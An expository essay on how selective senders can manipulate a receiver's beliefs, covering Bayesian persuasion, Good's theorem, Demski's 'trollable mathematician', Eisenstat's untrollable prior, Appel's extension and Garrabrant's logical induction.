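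A receiver has reasoned badly if she could have predicted how her own estimate would change. Suppose she knows that the sender will show her only digits of 5 or more but still counts every hidden digit as 4.5. Before he shows her anything, she can work out that there will be about ten such digits, each raising her estimate by 2.5 on average. She therefore expects her estimate to rise from 90 to 115, whatever the digits are. She should adopt 115 later only if she believes it will be a good estimate, and in that case she should adopt it now.

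A receiver's credences can average to her prior even if she reasons incorrectly. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) consider receivers who distort the credence that Bayes's rule would give them, always in the same way. The judge in the courtroom example might move only half as far from her prior of 0.3 as she should. Her credences would still average 0.3, but she would reach 0.5 only when the correct credence was at least 0.7. The prosecutor could then get at most 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of defendants convicted, compared with 60% before a Bayesian judge. A judge who moves one and a half times as far as she should, stopping at 0 or 1, would convict up to 69%. So a receiver's mistakes don't always make persuasion easier. De Clippel and Zhang prove that if the distortions can be reversed, no two such rules can be ranked across every possible set of payoffs.

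A receiver who ignores selection falls outside their class, because the size of her mistake depends on what the sender hid. Suppose he reports only heads. Whether he reports three heads from ten flips or none from four, there were four more tails than heads, so her credence that the coin favours heads should be 1/17. If she took the reports at face value, her credence would be 8/9 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, and no single correction could repair both.

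Other receivers rule out something that the sender knows is possible. *Hide or Surprise?* (Galperti 2015) describes a lawyer seeking damages from a judge who is sure that the loss was either $0 or $2, although it could also have been $1 or $3. The lawyer can arrange a report that nearly always means $1 and very occasionally means $2. The judge has ruled out $1, so she concludes that the loss was $2. She knows exactly how he generates his reports and conditions on them correctly, but her list of possibilities is incomplete. The lawyer can also surprise her with evidence that neither $0 nor $2 could produce. She then cannot apply Bayes's rule and must adopt a new prior. By mixing the two methods, he can get an average award of nearly $1.80, compared with $1.60 if he always hides the unexpected losses and $1.50 if he never does. A sender could similarly manipulate a receiver who has mistakenly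 ruled out a mathematical possibility.

### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have tried to build the averaging rule into heuristic estimators. In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for its estimate of a quantity Y after it has seen a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. Their condition, called iterated estimation, is

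G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

If the estimator has seen only some of the arguments, it should expect its estimate after seeing the rest to equal its current estimate. For example, before it sees a proof of the first of the twenty digits, it should expect its estimate afterwards to be 90.

The condition is hard to use to find a good estimator. An estimator could satisfy it trivially by recognizing questions about its own later estimates and repeating its current estimate. It also concerns what the estimator returns when its own code is part of the question, so we learn little from it about how the estimator handles simple sums. Christiano and his co-authors therefore tried a more concrete version called accuracy, which requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a known range of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors of the answer.

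This version ran into computational barriers. For products of random quantities with a joint bell-curve distribution, they proved that finding an accurate weighted sum of the predictors, the simplest kind of estimator, is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, which researchers generally believe no efficient algorithm can do. In a second test, on the permanent of a matrix, their accurate estimator sometimes returned negative answers for matrices of positive numbers, whose permanents must be positive. They concluded that the accuracy approach was unlikely to succeed. These results don't show that iterated estimation itself is infeasible.

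In any case, iterated estimation would not protect a receiver from selection. It applies to a set of arguments named in advance, such as the proofs of the first and second digits. "Whichever proofs raise the estimate" is not such a set, because its members depend on the digits. Christiano and colleagues recognized this limit in an appendix to their 2022 paper. To use arguments from an untrusted source robustly, a reasoner needs beliefs about how the source selected them. For example, if she knows that an argument was the most persuasive one available, she should also update on the fact that nobody found a stronger one. A heuristic estimator cannot do this because it takes in only the arguments. Christiano and colleagues think the estimator can still give reasonable estimates when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and can clarify how a reasoner should respond to an argument's content.

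### Good's theorem and the naive receiver

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent never lowers her expected utility by making a free observation before she chooses. This bears on whether a receiver would be better off refusing to look at what a selective sender offers. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces earlier versions of the result to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw.

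The proof is that observing lets her choose the best act for each result, instead of one act for all cases. Given any result, that act is at least as good as the one she would have chosen without looking. Averaging over the results, weighted by their probabilities, she can't expect to do worse by looking. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare her to a government that can set the best tax regime for each American state instead of imposing a single regime on the whole country.

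The theorem assumes that she maximizes expected utility and that the act of looking neither lowers her utility nor affects the events she is betting on. It also assumes that the possible observations form a partition, so that exactly one of them will occur, and that she conditions on the one that does.

The judge in the courtroom example meets these conditions. She would be right about 70 defendants in 100 if she acquitted everyone, and she is also right about 70 when she uses the prosecutor's test, so the test leaves her no worse off by her own standard.

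The naive receiver fails the last condition because she conditions on the digits she is shown, and statements about digits overlap. "The fourth digit is a 9" and "the fifth digit is a 0" are both true here, and the sender decides which one she hears. If she conditioned instead on which selection of digits the sender made, her possible evidence would form a partition, since he will show exactly one selection. Ahmed and Salow cite Geanakoplos for the point that taking a signal at face value can make Good's theorem fail.

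Her losses can be large. Suppose she can pay $100 for a contract worth $1 for each unit of the twenty-digit sum. She would decline while her estimate of the sum is 90. After seeing the nine high digits, she thinks the contract is worth $109.50, buys it, and loses $22. If the digits were random and the sender always showed her the high ones, she would buy almost every time and lose between $9 and $10 on average. She would do better not to look at the digits, though a receiver who counted each hidden digit as 2 could look safely.

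Ahmed and Salow argue that the partition condition can fail even without a sender. Someone glances at a clock face with 60 unmarked positions and can locate the hand only to within one position. If it points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is even, and loses. Had the hand been at an even position, she would have bet on odd and also lost. If she could tell exactly what she had learned, she would know where the hand was, but they argue that she may not be able to tell this from a glance. The naive receiver can avoid her mistake more easily, because she can see what the sender showed her and only has to consider why the sender chose it.

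Giving a selective sender's evidence less weight may seem safer, and research on the value of information offers some support for this caution. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) considers someone with credence 1/2 in a claim who can take a gamble that pays 20 if the claim is true and costs 30 if it is false. She should gamble only if her credence is above 3/5. If a result that justifies a credence of 9/16 moves her to 5/8, she gambles and loses 1.875 on average. Whitmeyer notes that a person who always moves too little can never do worse with information than without it, although she may do worse with more information than with less. He proves that, among rules that distort the Bayesian answer in a fixed way, only Bayes's rule guarantees that more information never hurts and sometimes helps.

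But "too little" here means less than the correct amount in the correct direction. When the sender shows the nine high digits, the correct estimate falls from 90 to 82, while the naive one rises to 109.5. A receiver who moves half as far as the naive estimate reaches 99.75, so she has still moved in the wrong direction.

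## Treating each proof as an event in a sequence

A suspicious receiver needs some idea of what the sender will show next. One sender looks easy to predict because he goes through every theorem of Peano arithmetic, starting with those that have the shortest proofs, and a short program could reproduce his list. But Demski's follow-up showed that spotting this pattern does not protect a receiver who keeps conditioning on the theorems themselves.

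Suppose the sender wants her to doubt x and proves "x implies y" for each theorem y on his list in turn. Each proof multiplies her odds on x by her credence in the new y, given x and everything he has shown so far. If she fully expected y, the factor is 1 and her odds don't change. Good predictions could limit the total fall in her odds if the factors approached 1 quickly enough. For example, if they fall short of 1 by 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, their product never drops below 1/2.

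But the product of the first n factors is her credence, given x, that the first n theorems are all true. Computable credences cannot give a positive probability to all the theorems being true together, so the product must shrink to zero, and so must her odds on x.

She can't expect the sender's next theorem without also believing it. A program that finds patterns in sequences typically starts by giving every simple pattern some positive probability. If she did that here, she would give positive credence to all the theorems of arithmetic being true together. Demski concludes that she must have credences that no algorithm can compute, be incoherent, or use a predictor too weak to become certain of even a simple pattern.

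A commenter on *All Mathematicians are Trollable* suggested controlling which proofs a mathematician sees. If a proof of "x implies y" were always followed by a proof of "not-x implies y", her credence in x would only fluctuate within some range. But a sender who wants to mislead her has no reason to follow this rule, so the protection has to come from how she forms her credences.

### Eisenstat's random list

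Eisenstat's solution, which Demski sets out in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, changes what the receiver conditions on. It first gives every sentence a fixed, positive probability of being drawn, and these probabilities add up to 1. An imaginary process then draws sentences at random forever, adding each one to a list unless it contradicts the sentences already there. Only contradictions that a truth table would reveal count. The receiver's starting credence in a sentence is the probability that it appears on the list.

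Demski had used random lists like this before. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the order in which the receiver learns things. When the sender shows her the first theorem, t, she conditions on "t came first". When he shows her the next theorem, u, she conditions on "u came second", and so on. In effect, she assumes that the sender picks sentences at random from the fixed distribution. A troll picks them deliberately, but Eisenstat's guarantees hold whatever order he chooses.

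Her prior alone would not protect her from Garrabrant's halving argument. It is computable and respects truth tables, so the argument would still work on her if she conditioned only on t being true.

For example, suppose the only sentences are x, its possible consequences y₁, y₂, … and the negations of all of these, each equally likely to be drawn. Her credence in x starts at 1/2. The sender now proves "x implies y₁". Under Eisenstat's rule, this counts against x only if "not-y₁" is drawn before x is settled. Four sentences are relevant, and each is equally likely to be drawn first. Drawing x first settles x as true, while drawing "not-x" or "not-y₁" first settles it as false. If y₁ is drawn first, the implication holds whether or not x is true, so her credence returns to 1/2. Averaging the four cases gives her a new credence of (1 + 0 + 0 + 1/2)/4 = 0.375.

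The same calculation works for several implications. The middle column gives the credence of a receiver who conditions only on the implications being true and who thinks that, given x, each consequence independently has a probability of 1/2.

| Implications he proves | Credence in x if she conditions on their truth | Credence in x under Eisenstat's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
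| 2 | 0.200 | 0.292 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

Her credence still falls, but there is a limit. As long as the sentences on the list leave x open, x could be the next sentence drawn. The chance of this is at least the drawing probability of x, since skipping contradictory sentences only makes the remaining ones more likely. Her credence in x therefore can't fall below that probability. By the same reasoning, it can't rise above 1 minus the drawing probability of "not-x".

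These fixed chances also make her credences computable. Suppose x and "not-x" each have drawing probability 0.001. At every step where x is still open, the chance of drawing one of them is at least 0.002, so the probability that x remains open after 5,000 draws is less than 1 in 20,000. A program could compute her credence in x to within that margin by working through the possible lists of 5,000 sentences, although no real computer would ever finish.

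### Why her credences settle

Her credence in x also converges, even if the sender never proves or refutes x. Demski gives a proof, and a reader of his post found a simpler way to do one step. Suppose x has drawing probability 0.001 and we want to show that her credence in it eventually stays within a range of 0.01. We choose a finite set of sentences that includes x and leaves out only sentences whose total drawing probability is below 0.000005. At any step, x is at least 200 times as likely to come up as all the outside sentences together, so the chance that one of them comes up before x is settled is less than 0.005.

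Her credence in x therefore depends almost entirely on which combinations of truth values for the sentences in the finite set are still possible. A theorem can rule out some of these combinations, but there are only finitely many, so the sender eventually rules out all the ones he ever will. After that, nothing he shows her can move her credence in x by as much as 0.01. The same reasoning works for any smaller positive amount.

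Two receivers who hear the same theorems in different orders will converge to the same credences, because the combinations eventually ruled out depend only on which theorems they hear. If they eventually hear every theorem of Peano arithmetic, these limiting credences are coherent with all of it. This convergence defeats Demski's original troll, who needed only theorems that his victim would eventually have heard anyway.

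But the proof gives no bound on how long any of this takes. A set of 100 unrelated sentences already has about 10³⁰ combinations of truth values, and the sender can choose which combinations to rule out first. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) raise a related objection to credences that an algorithm can reach only in the limit. They construct some that are coherent with arithmetic by going through all the sentences in a fixed order and keeping each one unless the axioms, together with the sentences already kept, refute it. An algorithm can produce guesses that converge to such a credence, but no one can tell at any stage how close the latest guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

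Scientists who use large samples routinely rely on results about the limit, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks. Mercier and his co-authors call credences without such a guarantee "wholly unsatisfying". Eisenstat's receiver is somewhat better off because an algorithm can compute what she should believe today, though she can't tell how far that is from what she will eventually believe.

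### The price of the guarantee

A floor of 0.001 gives little protection. In the example above, fewer than 500 consequences can have the same drawing probability as x, because the drawing probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But by proving that x implies nearly all of them, the sender could still lower her credence in x from 1/2 to about 0.002, which makes little practical difference from zero to anyone betting on x.

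Raising the floor for one sentence lowers it for others. At most 100 sentences can have a drawing probability of 0.01 or more, and each question needs two, one for x and one for "not-x". She can therefore guarantee that her credence stays between 0.01 and 0.99 for at most 50 open questions. Whatever margin she picks, the number is finite. This is awkward in mathematics, where questions often come in infinite families, such as whether the nth digit of π is a 7. There seems to be no good reason to guarantee this for the first 50 digits and not the rest.

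One critic of the prior argued that if the sender can move the receiver's credence freely between its floor and its ceiling, we learn nothing about x from that credence until someone proves or refutes x. The reply was that her credences still follow from a probability distribution over possible lists and that they converge. This is a fair answer about the long run, but it doesn't help a receiver who has to act next week, and she can't tell from the convergence proof whether the sender has finished moving her credence.

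With this prior, the receiver also cannot learn general patterns. Suppose a calculator has printed 10,000 sentences and she has seen a proof of every one. Most people would be confident in the next sentence, but she is not, because under her prior the earlier successes don't affect which sentences are drawn later. Nor does she learn about the sender. After a thousand sentences of the form "x implies y", she still expects the next one to come from the original distribution and never suspects that the sender is selecting them.

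She is safe partly because the sender can't teach her to expect certain kinds of sentence. If he could, he could make other sentences seem as unlikely as he wanted.

A receiver with Eisenstat's prior also knows too much in one respect. She rejects every contradiction that a truth table could reveal, so she can't be unsure about any question that a truth table settles. The receiver who saw a million true rows of a table and mistook the formula for a logical truth could not have made that error with this prior, because she would have given the claim credence 0 from the start. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, objects that people are plainly uncertain about such large logical puzzles.

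### A pool of candidate rules

Appel tried to fix both problems by letting the receiver learn which rules her list obeys. In Eisenstat's version, the only rule is that the list must not contain a truth-table contradiction. Appel replaces this rule with a growing pool of randomly chosen programs. Each program accepts or rejects a list of sentences within a time limit, and enters the pool only if it accepts the list so far.

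At each step, the procedure draws a sentence s and tests every program in the pool on two possible continuations of the list, one with s and one with "not-s". It removes programs that exceed the time limit or reject both. Some of the remaining programs accept only s and some accept only "not-s", and the total weights of these two groups determine each sentence's probability of being added to the list. If the group for s has weight 0.06 and the group for "not-s" has weight 0.02, s is added with probability 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. The procedure then removes the group whose sentence was not added. Programs that accept both continuations stay in the pool and don't affect the outcome.

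Trust in a calculator can be one of these rules. The program rejects any list that contains both "the calculator prints s" and "not-s". A receiver who learned this rule would believe the calculator's next output without having to predict it. Appel argues that she doesn't need to give positive probability to the calculator's entire endless list of outputs, which he thinks no computable prior of this kind can do. If the receiver updates on a list of true theorems, rules that always hold stay in the pool, and rules that conflict with them lose members each time the two disagree.

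Appel presented the benefits as likely but unproved, and soon found a problem. A rule can accept a list and later have to reject both s and "not-s", at which point the procedure discards the rule. The receiver may therefore become nearly certain that a rule which has always held will one day stop holding. Appel also saw no easy way to combine this design with ordinary sequence prediction. The computation depends on x or "not-x" appearing by some known time, but a good predictor may confidently predict that neither will appear for a very long time.

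Another drawback matters more for persuasion. The chance that x joins the list now depends on which programs are in the pool, so it no longer has a fixed minimum. A sender who could shape the pool with carefully chosen theorems might again drive her credence in x very low.

### Demski's argument about an honest speaker

In March 2020 Demski argued that this conflict between learning and safety is unavoidable. He labelled the result a theorem or conjecture and gave a sketch of the proof. The receiver in question distinguishes "T is true" from "the sender claims T at step n", as Eisenstat's does. Demski's claim is that she cannot meet all of these conditions:

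- **Rich hypotheses.** For any set of sentences that a program could list, she gives some positive probability to the sender's listing exactly that set.
- **Belief in his honesty.** Given that he claims T, her credence in T is 1.
- **Minimal consistency.** Her credences in a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- **Computability.** An algorithm can work out her credences.

None of the conditions requires her to know any mathematics. The second condition is the usual assumption about a sender who selects what to show but never lies.

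Suppose the sender is reciting the theorems of Peano arithmetic. The receiver initially gives this hypothesis a small probability, perhaps 0.001. Each sentence the sender claims eliminates the rival hypotheses that predicted something else, while this hypothesis always predicts correctly. After finitely many claims, her credence in it passes 0.9.

At that point, she is more than 90% sure that he will eventually claim any given theorem T. She also believes whatever he claims, so her credence in T must already be above 0.9. If she is minimally consistent, her credence in every refutable sentence must then be below 0.1. An algorithm that computed her credences would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. No algorithm can do this, so she cannot exist.

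The same contradiction defeated the receiver who tried to predict the troll, although now she keeps track of who said what. Eisenstat's receiver avoids it because her hypotheses are not rich. She gives probability zero to every particular infinite list of theorems, so she never becomes confident that she is listening to one. The suspicious receiver of the twenty digits avoids it because there are only finitely many digits to consider. Demski's argument doesn't invalidate her inferences, but it rules out a general-purpose version of her that could handle any honest sender and any mathematical subject.

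### Whether honesty is the source of the trouble

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that the honesty condition is too strong. It covers everything the sender will ever say, however far in the future, and so it "hides an unbounded quantifier". She described a receiver who faces an examiner as well as the sender. The examiner asks yes-or-no questions, adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer. The sender tells the receiver questions together with their answers. To use his honesty fully, the receiver would have to correctly answer any question that the sender will ever answer, even one he won't get to for a million years.

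Kosoy proposed a weaker belief, that the sender's answer is correct if he gives it within the next 1,000 steps. The receiver may be able to use this belief. She would not need a complete model of the examiner, because Kosoy's approach allows incomplete hypotheses, which make predictions about only some events. A receiver who learned this belief and a full simulation of the sender would correctly answer every question he had already covered or would cover in the next 1,000 steps.

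Demski liked the example because "the sender's answers are correct" seems simple, yet a Bayesian with limited computing power can't represent it. He compared it to relying on a calculator or a notepad. But he thought that weakening honesty was a radical departure from the usual Bayesian treatment of selected evidence, in which observing that someone has shown X implies X. It also bothered him that Kosoy's receiver could not conceive of perfect honesty. He would have preferred a receiver who could suspect that the sender was perfectly honest and then use approximations to reason about that possibility.

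Kosoy answered with a second version, in which the sender and the examiner both ask questions, wait for her answer and then reveal the truth. The belief that the sender is perfectly honest is now easy to use, since she only has to remember past answers and repeat them when either of them asks again. Simulating the sender in real time can also be feasible. But she can't handle the two beliefs together, because they would commit her to the answers he has yet to give, so she can learn each one without ever learning their combination.

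Rohin Shah, another researcher, first questioned a step in the proof, asking why the receiver couldn't be sure that the sender was reciting the theorems of arithmetic but be mistaken about what those theorems are. She might think it 99% likely that he would claim "not-T" when T is a theorem. Demski replied that the hypothesis she believes is a specific program, and that the program's output includes T at some step. If she is more than 50% sure of the program, she must also be more than 50% sure that he will claim T.

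Shah then argued that honesty was a distraction. He thought the problem came from asking the reasoner to consider now everything an endless process will ever produce, whether or not she believes what it produces. Demski agreed that the argument depends on this, but said that Bayesian belief requires it automatically. If a hypothesis implies a statement, the statement's probability given that hypothesis is immediately 1. A Bayesian cannot represent an implication that she hasn't yet worked out.

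Which of them is right depends on the sentences she has credences about. Suppose she has computable credences in sentences such as "he will claim T at some point". Once she is confident that he is listing the theorems and nothing else, these credences alone separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, even if she doesn't trust him. This supports Shah's diagnosis. If her credences about him cover only specific steps, such as "he will claim T at step 500", she can predict his list step by step without contradiction. Honesty is then essential to the proof, because the contradiction appears only when she believes him, which requires her credence in T to be at least as high as her credence that he will claim it at any given step, however remote.

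By the end of the exchange, Demski had conceded part of the point about emphasis. He had reached the argument by thinking about selected evidence, and it does cause trouble for the standard Bayesian account. But he thought the research result would be better presented as showing that Eisenstat's prior can't be modified to learn more richly. That seems the most useful reading. The receiver can have Eisenstat's guarantees, but to also recognize any pattern that a program could produce, she has to give up something else on Demski's list.

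### Later attempts

*The Impossibility of Rationally Analyzing Partisan News* (2023) gives a practical example, which its author thought Demski's essay lacked. A reader gets her news from two opposing camps. Every source reports selected facts about the same events, and some sources are reliable, but she doesn't know which. If one camp persuades her, she will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. The 2023 essay concludes that forming rational opinions from such news is intractable, and sometimes impossible to compute.

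Commenters were not convinced. One objected that the claim would not be very interesting if it followed just from the difficulty of updating on anything at all. The author replied that an algorithm can find approximate answers in a reasonable time if all the credences in a network of related claims stay away from 0 and 1, and that the difficulty here comes from having two mutually exclusive views of the world and not knowing when to switch between them. Another commenter asked for a mathematical definition of the network and a proof. A third noted that readers often don't have to rely on either camp, because they can look up the text of a law, a court's ruling or a scientific paper. The example illustrates well how hard it can be to judge selected evidence, but it doesn't establish the kind of impossibility Demski had in mind, because his proof depends on an endless list of theorems and the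 news contains nothing comparable.

In June 2026 Mercier and colleagues were still unsure how to define computable credences that learn logically. They suggested requiring only that someone who has learned A and that A implies B should be certain of B. Eisenstat's prior already meets this requirement, because "not-B" can never join a list that contains the other two sentences. The prior also shows that the requirement is too weak on its own, since a receiver can meet it and still learn nothing from a calculator that has been right 10,000 times. Logical induction, an earlier method from Garrabrant and colleagues, learns such patterns by trading on its predictions instead of conditioning on each proof as it arrives.

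## Logical induction and the order in which proofs arrive

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the receiver's credences as prices and let programs trade against her. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, describes this setting as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures". Any mistake the receiver keeps making lets one of the programs profit steadily, so she has to stop making it. No sender can drive her credence up and down forever, but she may stay wrong for longer than anyone can calculate in advance.

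### A market in mathematical claims

For every sentence x, the market has a share that pays $1 if x is true and nothing if x is false. The receiver's credence in x is the price of this share, and she must buy or sell at that price. Each day she receives more proved sentences, in a sequence that Garrabrant and colleagues call the deductive process. They compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

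A trader is a program that places orders every day, and its orders can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same method, notes that this particular limit is not crucial.

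To judge a trader, we value its holdings in every world that the proved sentences leave open. A "world" here is any assignment of true and false to sentences that respects words like "and" and "not", so some of these worlds are mathematically impossible. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but can rise without limit. The logical induction criterion is then:

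**No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.**

Suppose the receiver prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked only $4.50 by then. Each share is certain to pay $1 after that, so by day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and its gains keep growing. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose it pays $5 for ten shares of x at 20 cents each and ten of y at 30 cents each. Once someone proves "x or y", the shares are worth at least $10 together, even if nobody ever proves or disproves either sentence on its own.

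Unlike the usual Dutch book test, this criterion lets her lose some bets to a bookmaker who knows a digit of π that she doesn't. She fails it only if a fast method could win unlimited amounts from her at limited risk.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion for any deductive process. On day n, the algorithm takes the first n traders from a list of all the efficiently computable ones. It gives each trader a budget and shrinks any order that could lose more than the budget allows. It then adds up the orders, with less weight on traders further down the list, to form one combined trader, and searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

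For example, suppose the combined trader buys 100 × (0.8 − price) shares of x. It would buy 30 shares at a price of 0.5 and sell 10 at a price of 0.9. It wouldn't trade at 0.8, so the algorithm sets the price at 0.8. If the combined trader would buy at every price, the algorithm would set the price at $1, where buying can't make a profit.

This works because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. Without that rule, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so no price would stop it from trading. If its orders change gradually, there is some price at which it doesn't trade.

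The algorithm has to approximate these prices, so it lets the combined trader gain up to $1/2 on day 1, $1/4 on day 2, $1/8 on day 3, and so on. The total gain never reaches $1. The budgets and weights limit the traders' combined losses to $2, so if a single trader could exploit the market, its weighted winnings would eventually exceed everything the others could lose by more than $1. The combined trader would then gain more than $1, which is impossible.

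### What the receiver learns

The criterion makes her credence in every sentence converge. If her price for x kept dropping below 0.1 and climbing above 0.9, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high. The trader would never hold more than one share, so it would risk little while its profits grew without limit.

Similar arguments show that her credences become coherent in the limit. If she had seen a proof of x but her price settled at 0.9, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 10 cents each time. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* treats it as obvious that proved statements get probability 1. This algorithm guarantees that only in the limit, so her price may still be too low on the day the proof arrives.

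She also learns patterns among theorems before she sees the proofs. Suppose a fast program prints one provable sentence a day, and the proofs take longer and longer to arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues show that her credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, however slowly the proofs arrive. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy a share when the price was below 0.95, wait for the proof and make at least 5 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program to Ramanujan, who produced many results without rigorous proofs, and the receiver to Hardy, who checked enough of them to start trusting the rest.

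If a reasoner who uses logical induction faces a sequence of hard questions with no pattern the traders can find, she learns the right frequency. For example, her credence that a remote digit of π is a 7 approaches 10%, provided the digits are hard to predict.

### A sender who reacts to today's prices

A deductive process is any computable sequence of finite sets of sentences in which each set contains the one before. The definition does not limit what order the sentences arrive in, how fast they arrive or why they were chosen. The standard example is a machine that, by day n, has listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters, but a sender's selection also qualifies.

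The theorem still applies if he waits for today's prices before choosing tomorrow's theorem, provided his rule for choosing is computable. He shows her some theorems on day 1, and she calculates her prices from them. He applies his rule to those prices to choose what to show her on day 2, and so on. A single program could run both his rule and her algorithm and print everything he will have shown by day n, so his choices are a computable sequence like any other. This is not circular, because her algorithm sets her prices for day n using only what she has seen up to day n.

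His rule can even contain a full copy of her algorithm, as long as the rule always produces an answer. The proof that her credences settle hardly depends on his rule being computable, because the trader in that proof uses only prices. The result about learning patterns does depend on it, because the trader there simulates the deductive process to determine which of its purchases have paid off. The simulation may be slow, so the trader runs it for a limited time each day and treats each purchase as unsettled until the simulation gives an answer.

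The theorems he never shows her matter more than the timing of those he does. The guarantees hold only if his sentences are consistent, as true theorems are. Her credences become coherent with all of Peano arithmetic only if he also eventually shows enough theorems to rule out every world that contradicts it. Otherwise her credences still converge, but they are coherent only with what he has shown. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that her limiting credence in a sentence stays strictly between 0 and 1 if the sentences in the deductive process neither prove nor disprove it. A sender can therefore keep her from ever becoming certain of x by permanently withholding its proof and everything else that would establish it.

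In that case her limiting credence in x is at least C/2^k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and C is a positive constant. For a sentence that needs 100 bits, the lower bound is about C/10³⁰, and the theorem gives no value for C.

### How far and how often he can move a price

The logical induction criterion puts no limit on a receiver's credence on any particular day, including a day when she has to act. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if someone sets all her prices to zero on day 23, she still satisfies the criterion, because no trader can make unlimited profits from a finite number of bad days.

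Their algorithm guarantees more than the criterion requires, and the proof that it works also gives a limit on the number of swings. The combined trader gains less than $1 in total, and the other traders can lose at most $2 between them. So any one trader's weighted profit is at most $3. If the trader is tenth on the list and has a budget of $1, its weight is 1/2¹¹, so it can gain at most $3 × 2¹¹ = $6,144.

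Suppose this is the trader that buys x when its price is low and sells when it is high. It has to change its orders gradually, so it starts buying when the price falls to 0.3 and finishes by 0.1, then starts selling when it rises to 0.7 and finishes by 0.9. Each full swing from below 0.1 to above 0.9 earns the trader at least 40 cents. After day 10, the sender can cause no more than about 15,000 such swings, whatever theorems he chooses. If the trader is fiftieth on the list, the limit is about 1.7 × 10¹⁶. The limit tends to be larger for longer sentences, because the trader's program has to specify x.

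The same argument gives a lower bound on her price, but it is too low to be useful. A trader can buy one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on, and spend less than $1 in total. If this trader is tenth on the list, then after several thousand days the price of a sentence that nobody has refuted can't drop below roughly 1/2^6150.

A swing can last any length of time. The sender could hold her credence in a true sentence near 0.1 for a million days, and the trader waiting to sell would earn nothing until it rose. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can calculate how long recovery will take. Suppose an algorithm could name, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which her price stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one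 for a price that is too low after its deadline. The first search succeeds if the sentence is provable. Otherwise, the sentence's price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds for some small enough margin. But no algorithm can decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable.

### Computing power on both sides

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" but don't specify it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and tries out possible prices. Each day the algorithm searches for suitable prices by brute force. Even if it considered only whole cents, ten sentences would have 101¹⁰ possible lists of prices, or about 10²⁰. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory provides no useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

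The sender may have much more computing power than the traders. The receiver's credences still converge and become coherent with whatever he shows her, since neither result depends on his computing power. But she may never learn a pattern that takes too long for any efficient trader to find. If he picks theorems by such a pattern, his choices may look random to her.

He can't use this advantage to bias her freely. Suppose a fast program can write down a sequence of statements, all of which he eventually settles, and she gives a credence of about 0.9 to some of them when they come up. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the proportion of those that are true approaches a limit, the limit is about 0.9, even if he knew every answer in advance.

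The proportion may never approach a limit, though. In their example, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single digit of π that is too hard to compute determines whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. A credence of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence, but she may give it to a billion sentences in a row that all turn out to be true. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning close to her credence.

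A trader with more computing time could still beat her. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows that when a market's price changes at every step according to a known program, a trader who can run the program ahead of time can profit at every step. The limit on traders' computing time prevents this kind of attack, because her algorithm is far too slow for an efficient trader to run in full.

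Extra computing power gives such a trader more of a head start than a permanent advantage. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that her prices, taken only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (the nth being day 2^(2^n)), satisfy the criterion even against traders whose computing time can grow exponentially. The next day on the list is about 4.3 billion, so the head start soon becomes too long for anyone to wait out.

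### Learning from proofs without conditioning

Demski's troll relies on a receiver who conditions on each theorem. A logical inductor, which is Garrabrant and colleagues' term for a receiver who meets their criterion, doesn't have to. Her credence in x may fall after a proof of "x implies y", but if her credence keeps recovering after such falls, a trader will learn to buy x whenever it falls.

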